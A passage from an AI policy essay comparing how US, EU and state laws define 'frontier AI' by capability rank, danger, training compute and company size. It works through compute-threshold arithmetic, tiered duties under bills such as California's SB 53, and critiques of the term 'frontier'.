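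Models further down the rankings can also be dangerous. Claude Haiku 5.5 is a small, cheap model that may or may not qualify under the twelve-month rules. Anthropic says it is "not at the frontier", but treats it as having CB-1 capabilities and released it with the same biological safeguards as Opus 5. There is therefore a good case for counting it as frontier AI under the danger-based definition.

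Because Haiku 5.5 was not at the frontier, Anthropic also tested it less thoroughly, using only automated tests for CB-1 and leaving out those with human experts and participants. This is defensible, since the company had already decided to apply the safeguards and Haiku 5.5 scored below Opus 5 on the automated tests. But models do not rank in the same order on every task. On the part of one test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences, Haiku 5.5 did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences. If developers routinely look less closely at lower-ranked models, they are more likely to miss a danger that does not rise with general ability.

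### Narrow biological models

Some dangerous models have only narrow abilities. A model trained on genetic sequences might help design a pathogen but be unable to answer a question in English. Anderljung and colleagues left such models to more targeted laws because someone who trains a model to find more toxic compounds or more virulent pathogens intends the harm, or at least foresees it, and so is easier to hold liable.

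This works for a model that somebody builds as a weapon. It works less well when a user finds a harmful use for a tool built for a good purpose, as researchers did when they asked a drug-discovery system for poisons. Raman and colleagues also worry that a focus on advanced general models draws attention away from the harm that existing models could do in combination with smaller, specialised tools. A chatbot that can operate a biological design tool might give a novice abilities that neither program offers alone.

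Executive Order 14110 dealt with narrow models awkwardly. It defined a dual-use foundation model as having broad training data and a wide range of uses, which a model of genetic sequences would probably not have. Yet its temporary compute rule covered models trained mainly on biological sequence data, at a threshold one-thousandth of that for other models. Officials evidently considered such models dangerous enough to report, but a separate category for them would have been clearer.

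### Danger comes to light late

The main objection to a danger-based definition is that nobody knows what a model can do until a developer has trained and tested it. If a law required safety tests only for dangerous models, a company would have to test its model to find out whether the law applied. The law would also apply too late to require some precautions. Thieves can steal a model before its release, so a developer needs good security during training, when the model's abilities are still uncertain.

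Anderljung and colleagues saw this problem and wanted a definition that a developer could apply before training begins. Some of them preferred to drop the danger test and define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities. The paper also considers exempting any new model likely to perform worse than one that has already proved safe. The exempt group would grow as regulators learned more. But regulators would have to predict how well a new model will perform, and a model trained with less computing may make up for this with better data or a more efficient algorithm. Haiku 5.5's result with RNA sequences is a small example of how such a prediction can fail.

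Koessler and colleagues offer a better reply, which is to use different measures at different stages. Developers can forecast training compute before training starts, so a compute threshold can be an easy first filter for choosing which models need closer scrutiny and basic precautions such as security. Capability tests then determine which of those models need stronger safeguards. Risk estimates help set the capability thresholds, and could play a larger part if they become more reliable. Koessler and colleagues insist that compute should not decide whether a company may release a model, because it is too weakly related to risk.

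This answers the objection, but only by using a criterion other than danger to choose which models to examine. The tests can show that a model that meets that criterion is harmless, but a developer who trains a dangerous model with too little computing power to meet it would never have to run them.

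## Frontier as a quantity of training compute

Legislators who define frontier AI by training compute get a definition that a developer can apply before training begins, using figures it has to work out anyway. In return, these legislators accept that the definition will miss dangerous models trained with little compute. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this tradeoff thoroughly in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They call compute a crude guide to risk, but argue that it is the most suitable measure for deciding which general-purpose models regulators should look at.

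The case for defining frontier AI by training compute starts from scaling laws, the pattern researchers have found that models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting text. Smaller errors usually bring better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it, and its failures matter more because more people rely on it. Each of these relationships is imprecise, because abilities can appear suddenly and the harm they cause depends on who uses them.

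Developers also know a model's training compute early. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips, so companies budget for them carefully and forecast the compute they will use. EU law depends on such forecasts. The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total before the main pre-training run and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer with a lower estimate has to keep monitoring the total throughout development.

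A company might avoid a rule based on benchmarks by lowering its score on one test without making its model much less capable. To avoid a rule based on training compute, it would have to train with less, which would give it a worse model if it changed nothing else. Whoever supplies the chips can also check how much a customer used them without seeing the training data or the model's design. Heim and Koessler concede that better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, but they regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That is fair to developers, but a regulator may still want to examine a model that falls below the threshold for this reason.

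A compute threshold also exempts small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. These figures cover only the chips for the final large run, at what they call a rather optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100. Few universities or start-ups could pay that much. The protection weakens over time, however, because the amount of computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips had been doubling every 2.1 years. If that trend has continued, a run that cost $70 million in mid-2024 costs about half as much now.

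### A first filter

Heim and Koessler, like Koessler and colleagues, use compute only as a first filter, with capability tests to follow. They compare this with how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk. Officials first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carry out a full assessment only if it does. Similarly, the EU requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although a platform with 50 million users may be harmless.

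They argue that because the filter is crude, it should mainly trigger modest duties such as notifying the government and testing the model. Precautions against theft could also begin at the threshold, as long as the developer can drop them if the model proves safe.

The laws mostly follow this plan. President Biden's executive order required companies to report on their training plans, security and test results. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the biggest developers to publish how they assess whether a model above the compute threshold has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. That threshold brings a developer under the law, and the developer's own capability thresholds then determine the safeguards.

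This is a good answer to the complaint that many models above the line are harmless, since their developers lose only some time on paperwork and tests. It does less to justify the line in fields where compute and ability are not closely related. Heim and Koessler, for instance, doubted whether the executive order's lower threshold for biological models made sense. Researchers had not established scaling laws for specialised biological tools, whose abilities depend much more on data quality. These tools also need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them could cover many laboratories.

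They argue that most AI rules should not depend on compute. A developer can infringe copyright, for example, whatever the size of its training run.

### How to calculate it

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic. The total is therefore about six operations for each parameter and each token:

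training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens uses 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, of training compute. This is above the EU's threshold but well below the one in the American state laws. A model with 400 billion active parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds.

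Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process a given token. A "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models instead use a design called a mixture of experts, in which the network contains many separate blocks and sends each token through only a few. If the 100 billion active parameters in the first example belonged to a model with a trillion parameters in total, someone who put the total into the formula would get 1.2 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that it was a frontier model in California. The correct answer would still be 1.2 × 10^25, because the law's threshold applies to operations the computer performed, and it performed none with the parameters that were idle for each token.

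The European Commission gives the formula with total parameters, but offers it only for some dense models. Developers of other designs can count the operations in one pass through the network and multiply by the number of passes. They can also work from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used H100 chips for 370,000 chip-hours. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips achieved half of that, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This method suits outside checks because it requires no knowledge of the model's design. At half of peak speed, the 25,000-chip data centre described earlier would take about three months to reach 10^26 FLOP, twice as long as at full speed.

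Neither method is exact. The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it to be accurate within 30%, so a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10^25 and exceeded the 10^25 threshold. Only a reported figure below about 7.7 × 10^24 rules that out. Heim and Koessler did not think the choice of method was critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, compute grows 30% in a little over two months. The margin matters more to a smaller company whose models stay close to the threshold.

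### The wording in each law

A threshold is sufficient if crossing it alone puts a model in the regulated category, and necessary if no model can enter the category without crossing it. The table compares seven definitions on this point.

| Law | Threshold | Role of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023; revoked 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Necessary and sufficient for the reporting duties, pending detailed conditions from the Department of Commerce |
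| SB 1047, May 2024 version (California; never law) | More than 10^26 operations, or enough that the model should perform as well as one trained with that much in 2024 | The 10^26 line is sufficient but not necessary |
| SB 1047, final version (California; vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million; separate figures for fine-tuned models | Necessary for a newly trained model but not sufficient |
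| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumptive, and not necessary |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Necessary and sufficient for a foundation model |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 (New York; from 1 January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Necessary and sufficient for a foundation model |
| SB 315 (Illinois; from 1 January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Necessary and sufficient for a foundation model |

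When Heim and Koessler compared the American and European compute thresholds in 2024, the American one was ten times higher, which reflected a difference in policy. The EU's threshold covered the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, while nobody had officially reported a model above the American threshold. A regulator who thought existing models might already be dangerous would choose the lower threshold, and one concerned mainly about the next generation would choose the higher.

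The EU's threshold is the only one in the table that a developer can contest by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. Its evidence can include benchmark results, forecasts and details of the model's design. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, and the extra duties continue while it considers the arguments. It also considers how far the model is above the threshold, so a developer at 1.1 × 10^25 has a better chance of an exemption than one at 10^26. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials can also designate models below the threshold.

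The Commission uses a much lower figure to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. It normally expects a general-purpose model to have been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and to be able to generate language or produce images or video from text. This is only a guide. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech or only play chess.

The three state laws exclude such models because they cover only foundation models. But the temporary rule in Biden's order applied to "any model" above the compute threshold, so a weather model trained with enough compute would have had to be reported.

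The two versions of SB 1047 addressed opposite problems with a fixed compute threshold. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the May 2024 version added its performance clause in case better algorithms made the threshold too high. A model trained with only 2 × 10^25 operations would still have counted if its developer could expect it to match a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this clause with the cost requirement, which would exclude more models as computing became cheaper.

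*Legal Considerations* assumed that 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million, in which case the cost requirement would have changed nothing at first. Heim and Koessler estimated the cost at $70 million. If they were right, the requirement would immediately have raised the effective threshold to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The first assumption may be closer, because Heim and Koessler used an optimistic price, whereas the bill specified average market prices. The disagreement shows a drawback of using cost, because two careful developers could do the same amount of training and reach different conclusions about whether the law applied.

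The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also had a $100 million cost requirement. On signing it, she objected that it imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), drops the cost requirement and adopts California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word.

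The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same threshold and counting rule but imposes different duties. The governor signed it in July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The federal government now has no equivalent figure. A later executive order created a voluntary scheme for "frontier models" but left the compute level for the director of the National Security Agency to decide, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

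### Which computing counts

Nobody disputes that pre-training compute counts, but Heim and Koessler wanted to count only that. They pointed out that the evidence for scaling laws came from pre-training, and that counting fine-tuning could mean measuring the same model many times, because developers may fine-tune it repeatedly. Fine-tuning also added little to the total in 2024. It usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model.

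Reinforcement learning has since undermined the argument that post-training is too small to matter. Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter reported in a 2025 article that the compute used to train models to reason was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. They predicted that reasoning training could soon take up most of the training compute for leading models.

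The EU and the three states all count post-training. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and the same again for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the model counts as a frontier model in California, but under Heim and Koessler's method it would fall well below the threshold. Counting post-training is the better choice, given how much reinforcement learning now contributes.

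Adding the two figures together still wrongly treats every operation as equally useful. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. On GPQA Diamond, the test of scientific reasoning, the score rose from 48% to 77%. According to Epoch AI, the same amount of extra pre-training would have changed almost nothing. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering, and none of these laws counts the compute a model uses to answer questions, or tools such as web search or a coding environment.

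A model's total training compute can rise after its release, because the state laws require the developer to count any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model released at 9 × 10^25 operations could therefore become a frontier model through an update. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) raises this possibility about the New York act. The European Commission also treats everything a company does to a model after pre-training starts as part of developing the same model.

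A harder question is whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text generated by GPT-4o, and Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about a quarter of its pre-training compute budget, an unusually large share. Biden's order did not count this compute. The state laws do not mention it, and their reference to the "original training run" probably excludes it.

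The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, including data the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples to find the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, while training takes about six because it also adjusts the parameters. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best trillion. Generating them all takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer then trains a new model with 100 billion active parameters on the trillion tokens it kept and nine trillion others, the training takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model's total is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, though neither the generation nor the training would have crossed it alone.

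Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and most of the relevant computing may have gone into training the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. The Commission tells developers to leave the teacher's training compute out of the student's total, and the state laws do not add it either. A distilled model can therefore be far more capable than one would expect from its compute total.

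There are good reasons to leave a teacher model's training compute out of its student's total. If it were included, a tiny model designed to run on a phone would count as frontier AI whenever its teacher did. A company that trains on a competitor's outputs may also have no way to find out how much compute the competitor used.

New York's original act separately covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The March 2026 amendments removed this clause along with the general cost requirement. That made the law simpler and more consistent with California's, but none of the definitions in the table now explicitly covers distilled models.

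The Commission excludes other computing that helps to produce a capable model, such as the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers partly credited such a scoring system for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Commission also excludes safety tests, exploratory research, and failed experiments in generating data. It reasons that such research improves a model only through the lessons people learn from it.

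Each of these rules is sensible, but together they make the total harder to check. A company that rents out chips can see how many hours a customer used them, but it cannot easily tell why the customer threw away a batch of text. The computing counts if the same process produced better samples, but not if the experiment failed. Heim and Koessler's narrower measure would be easier for outsiders to verify. The EU's count is closer to what makes a model capable, but it relies more on developers' own records.

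### When another company modifies the model

Many companies modify models that others trained. In the EU, they take on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission wanted to avoid treating every fine-tuned version as a new model, and it limits the duties of companies that exceed the threshold too.

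A third of the original training compute is 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the smaller model in the worked examples and 4 × 10^25 FLOP for the larger. The larger figure has an odd consequence, because a company could use 3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the bigger model without becoming responsible for it, even though using that much to train a new model would be three times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A proportional rule is most lenient towards people who modify the largest models, which are likely to be the most capable.

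The final version of SB 1047 set a fixed threshold, covering anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. For a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, this was close to the EU's threshold of one third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26, a company could use more than five times as much compute on modifications under the EU's rule before it became responsible.

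California and New York set no separate compute threshold for modifications by other companies. Their counting rule includes the original training run, so a lightly modified copy of a frontier model would seem to be a frontier model too. But both laws define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. A company that only fine-tuned the copy has not, so it is not a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine likewise reads the New York act as not covering companies that merely use, host or build on other people's models. The Illinois definition leaves out the requirement about how much computing the person has used, which gives lawyers more room to argue over whether such a company is covered.

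## Frontier as a kind of company

The state laws impose duties on developers but identify those developers by the models they have trained. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose identifying companies by their spending instead. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, regardless of which models it has trained. They offer the figure as an illustration, which legislators could change.

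One reason for this approach is that some risks at the frontier come from a company's conduct rather than a model's properties. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent such failures. Rules about models above some threshold would miss all these failures. They could also miss much of the risk when a developer uses an unreleased model internally, for instance to trade on financial markets, because that risk depends partly on the staff and other systems involved.

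A company can also combine its own models dangerously, much as a novice might combine a chatbot with a biological design tool. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Hundreds of small models working in parallel pose a similar problem if each is below the compute threshold.

Companies are also easier to keep track of than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier and expect the group to change more slowly than its models. A rule about models has to specify when an updated model becomes a new one. California's SB 53 requires a report on each "substantially modified" version, but leaves large developers to explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide what is substantial. A rule about companies could instead require regular reports on any major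 new capability in any of a company's models.

A spending threshold also avoids a bad incentive. If a developer's duties began only when it found a dangerous capability, it would have a reason not to look for one.

American law already regulates some industries by company. Many rules for banks depend on the bank's size, while rules for medicines start from the individual drug. A drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI service is more like a bank, because its developer has to keep watching for new attacks. The bank comparison fits models that companies run on their own servers. An open-weight model is closer to a drug, because its developer cannot monitor or recall the copies.

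### The two tiers in SB 53

SB 53 adds a revenue test to its compute threshold. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the law's requirements apply only to large frontier developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

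Legislators added the revenue test, originally set at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A later Assembly analysis lists the increase to $500 million among several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

The main duties, from the text that AGORA reproduces, are as follows:

| Provision of SB 53 | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
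|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model | No | Yes |
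| Send the state regular summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company | No | Yes |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The last row limits enforcement of the first three. A smaller frontier developer that hides a safety incident breaks the law, but the Attorney General cannot seek this penalty against it. Employees can still sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation.

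Some of the duties on large developers concern the practices that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased models from theft, governs itself and manages the risks of internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that a law that combined a model-based test with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step.

SB 53 only partly treats "frontier" as a kind of company, because most of its duties apply only to a company's frontier models. A large developer could release a very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without publishing a transparency report on it. The whistleblower rules are broader. They define catastrophic risk in terms of any foundation model, so safety staff at a frontier developer can also report dangers from its smaller models.

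### Three invented developers

Alder is a retailer with revenue of $40 billion a year. It spends $3 billion a year on frontier AI research and development, and its best model took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. Alder has no duties under SB 53, even though its revenue is 80 times the law's cutoff for a large developer, because it has never trained a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations.

Birch is a start-up that has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its revenue was $60 million last year and $80 million over the past three years. Over those three years it spent $1.5 billion of its investors' money on AI, including $1.1 billion in the past twelve months. Birch is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases the model, it has to publish the release date, supported languages and types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It must also report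 safety incidents, avoid making misleading statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. It does not have to write a safety framework or disclose whether it has tested the model for help with biological weapons, though the model took more than seven times as much computing to train as Alder's.

Cedar is a software company with revenue of $2 billion. Birch has let anyone download its model, and Cedar fine-tunes a copy with 10^24 operations. Cedar's version counts as a frontier model, but Cedar is not a frontier developer because it only modified the model. It has no duties under SB 53, even if its fine-tuning removed Birch's safeguards.

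If Birch's revenue rose to $900 million in 2027, the company would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, because the law uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. By then Birch might have released several more models.

### The proposals of 2026

A bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action since its referral to committee that day. The bill has three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and all of them require a model trained with more than 10^26 operations:

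- Frontier developers of any size would publish a report on each new frontier model, including risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents.
- Large frontier developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would also publish a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly independent audit.
- Very large frontier developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also hire a licensed outside body to assess continually whether their precautions were adequate.

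The figures include affiliates and cover the preceding 36 months, so a developer that spends $350 million a year could reach the large tier. That spending is far below Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample threshold of $1 billion a year.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier developer's work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the developer's size. This is a sensible way to use tiers, because a small firm may not be able to afford audits, but its model could still pose such a risk.

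The revenue conditions are harder to defend. Birch, with three-year revenue of $80 million, would be a large frontier developer under the bill. With $40 million, it would have stayed in the lowest tier however much it spent. A laboratory with rich investors and no product could spend $10 billion without having to publish a safety framework. The spending test is awkward too, because the bill text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) counts spending on security and evaluation. A developer close to a threshold could therefore cross it by testing its models more thoroughly.

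In California, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on 7 December 2026. The bill defines a "very large frontier developer" as one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past twelve months, including computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, give this definition in *Analyzing SB 27*.

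From April 2027, SB 27 would cap the share of computing that these companies may devote to frontier research and development. It would also make them wait before using a new model to help build better ones. The bill as introduced leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank. The cap is a clear reason to define "frontier" by company, because it concerns how a company divides its computing among all its activities.

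| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | No duties | No duties | Very large frontier developer |
| Birch | Frontier developer, not large | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
| Cedar | No duties | Unclear | Not a very large frontier developer |

Cedar's status under the FRONTIER Act is unclear. The summary describes a frontier developer as any entity that has trained a frontier model and does not mention SB 53's condition that the developer itself must have used that much computing.

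Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover a rich company like Alder, but SB 53 does not. In SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the company tests only determine which developers above the compute threshold have extra duties, so they never cover a company whose models all fall below it. SB 27 also covers only companies with at least one large model, but its lower threshold would exclude few companies that spend a billion dollars a year on frontier AI.

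Another California bill introduced the same day, AB 1, would apply its strictest rules to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026). It would also lower SB 53's model threshold to 10^25 (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). Mowshowitz expects opponents to say that AB 1 and SB 27 favour the leading laboratories, but he argues that the bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage because the meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories.

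The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would override state rules on the subjects it covers, including SB 53. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a separate federal draft would suspend state laws on model development for three years.

### What the size of a company misses

A company's size is a poor guide to danger once capable models are widely available. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters anyone can download, scored slightly higher than Meta's Muse Wonder on the general index discussed earlier. If a model like that could help someone make a weapon, a firm with ten employees could run it as easily as a large one. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

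Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this objection but reply that the biggest developers would still create distinctive risks, such as new kinds of deception that arise during training. Rules for those companies would therefore remain necessary, even if no longer sufficient. They admit that they have no very good answer for the many systems behind the frontier. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and worry that strict controls on possessing models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation.

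This is a reasonable reply, but it means a company-based definition can identify only the firms that are likely to encounter new dangers first and should report what they find, not everyone who might cause a disaster.

Revenue is an especially weak measure of danger because it reflects what customers buy rather than what a model can do. Defenders of the revenue test can answer that SB 53 uses it only to decide which developers can afford the heavier duties. That is a reasonable way to assign expensive audits, but a developer like Birch, which spends over a billion dollars a year, can afford to publish a summary of its safety tests whatever its revenue.

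Spending is a better guide than revenue to both danger and the ability to pay, but it is harder to check. Revenue appears in ordinary company accounts, while calculating frontier research spending requires someone to decide how much of an engineer's salary to count. This matters in California, where officials reviewing SB 53's definitions must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, as the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains.

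SB 27 makes the count even harder. Lifland and colleagues point out that only research and development on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the bill's $1 billion spending threshold. They worry that a company could easily stay below it by moving work to smaller models. The company test would then have the same weakness as a compute threshold.

SB 53 also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. If Alder bought Birch outright, Birch would immediately become a large frontier developer, because Alder's revenue from the previous year would count. If Alder bought 30% of Birch and supplied its chips, the result would depend on whether that amounted to control, which the law does not define.

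A developer might also divide its spending among several companies to keep each one below a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with such schemes, for example through the tests of common control used in banking. They add that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

A test of common control works well against sham companies, but Lifland and colleagues describe a harder case. Under SB 27, independent start-ups could use a very large developer's newest models for AI research without a waiting period, and their work would not count towards the developer's cap. The results might then reach the developer. The test would not help, because the start-ups really would be independent.

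## The case against the category

People who define "frontier AI" by rank, danger, compute or company size all assume that the category is useful. Some critics would drop it, or at least stop treating it as the part of AI that most needs new laws. Gina Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argued that the term does harm and that people should reject "so-called" frontier AI. The paper *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* notes Helfrich's criticism but still uses the term, with a definition that follows the British government's.

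Critics object that the word "frontier" has associations that suit the companies building the models. They also argue that a category limited to the most advanced models draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. A new name would not answer this second objection.

### What the word suggests

In *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2024) argue against the metaphor by drawing on the history of the American West. In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner explained American character and government through the settlement of the West. From the 1980s, Patricia Nelson Limerick and other historians replied that white settlers had used the idea of a frontier to justify subjugating other people. Sanders and Schneier call this a "permission structure" and fear that AI will provide another one. If people see AI as open territory, whoever gets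 there first can feel entitled to take what is there and deal with the law later.

Critics compare AI companies to gold miners in 1840s California, who trespassed on public land yet could claim the minerals they found and use the water. These companies have trained models on copyrighted work under legal theories that courts had not tested. OpenAI paid Kenyan workers little more than a dollar an hour to process training data, some of it describing murder and child abuse. According to Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* (2026), some critics also compare the collection of data from Indigenous groups and people of colour to the seizure of land.

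These are serious complaints about what companies did, but the word "frontier" probably had little to do with it. Sanders and Schneier also mention Uber and Airbnb, which ignored or got around local laws without anyone calling them frontier companies. The merits of the remedies Sanders and Schneier propose, such as fair employment for data workers and a publicly owned alternative to corporate AI, don't depend on the term. They also use the phrase "frontier AI models" themselves.

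They also worried in early 2024 that the United States would remain a "largely unregulated frontier". Since then, however, legislators in California, New York and Illinois have used "frontier" to identify the developers that must follow extra rules.

The geographer Stephanie Wakefield (2026), in *Frontier Panic*, objects to the term for that reason. She too draws on Turner, but she values the frontier as a dangerous and open place where new things appear. In her account, AI companies and safety researchers took a word for the leading edge and used it to restrict access that they themselves control. She fears that advanced AI will become a closed corporate service instead of something a teenager can take apart in a garage.

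Critics disagree about whether the word "frontier" implies permission or prohibition. Nerlich compared "frontier AI" to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, since the term can mean either pioneering or threatening. If readers interpret the metaphor this differently, it probably has no single effect on policy.

The ambiguity may still be useful to companies. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that unclear AI terms can mislead in ways that consistently favour powerful actors and leave vulnerable people with the risk. One of its examples is "bias", which can make discrimination sound like a technical fault. "Frontier" can be used in a similar way. A company can tell customers that its frontier model is the best available, and tell legislators that frontier models are so unusual that they need the company's advice on how to regulate them. The AI Now Institute, which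 studies the power of technology companies, similarly argues that enthusiasm for AI and warnings of extinction both present AI as supremely capable. This argument is better than the one about the Wild West because it depends on how companies can use the word today.

### Who sets the agenda

Jack Stilgoe complained that ministers had let the AI industry set the agenda for the Bletchley summit. He called the risks on that agenda "mostly imaginary" and said the government had missed a chance to lead on regulation. He wanted ministers to discuss "people's actual hopes and fears for AI". Nerlich reports that Stilgoe and others planned a fringe event for the day before the summit, on topics including policing, workers' rights, education and AI's effects on the climate.

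Other critics have explained why the industry might prefer to talk about distant dangers. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, begins with the American cigarette executives who met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence about smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead swamp the debate with potential future risks. In a paper on medical ethics, Jecker (2024) and her co-authors also argue that focusing on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, diverts attention from immediate risks.

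Such a motive doesn't show that the dangers are unreal. Tobacco companies denied that their product was harmful, whereas AI companies say that theirs might be, which gives governments a reason to restrict it. But a company can benefit from a true warning, especially if it also helps write the rules.

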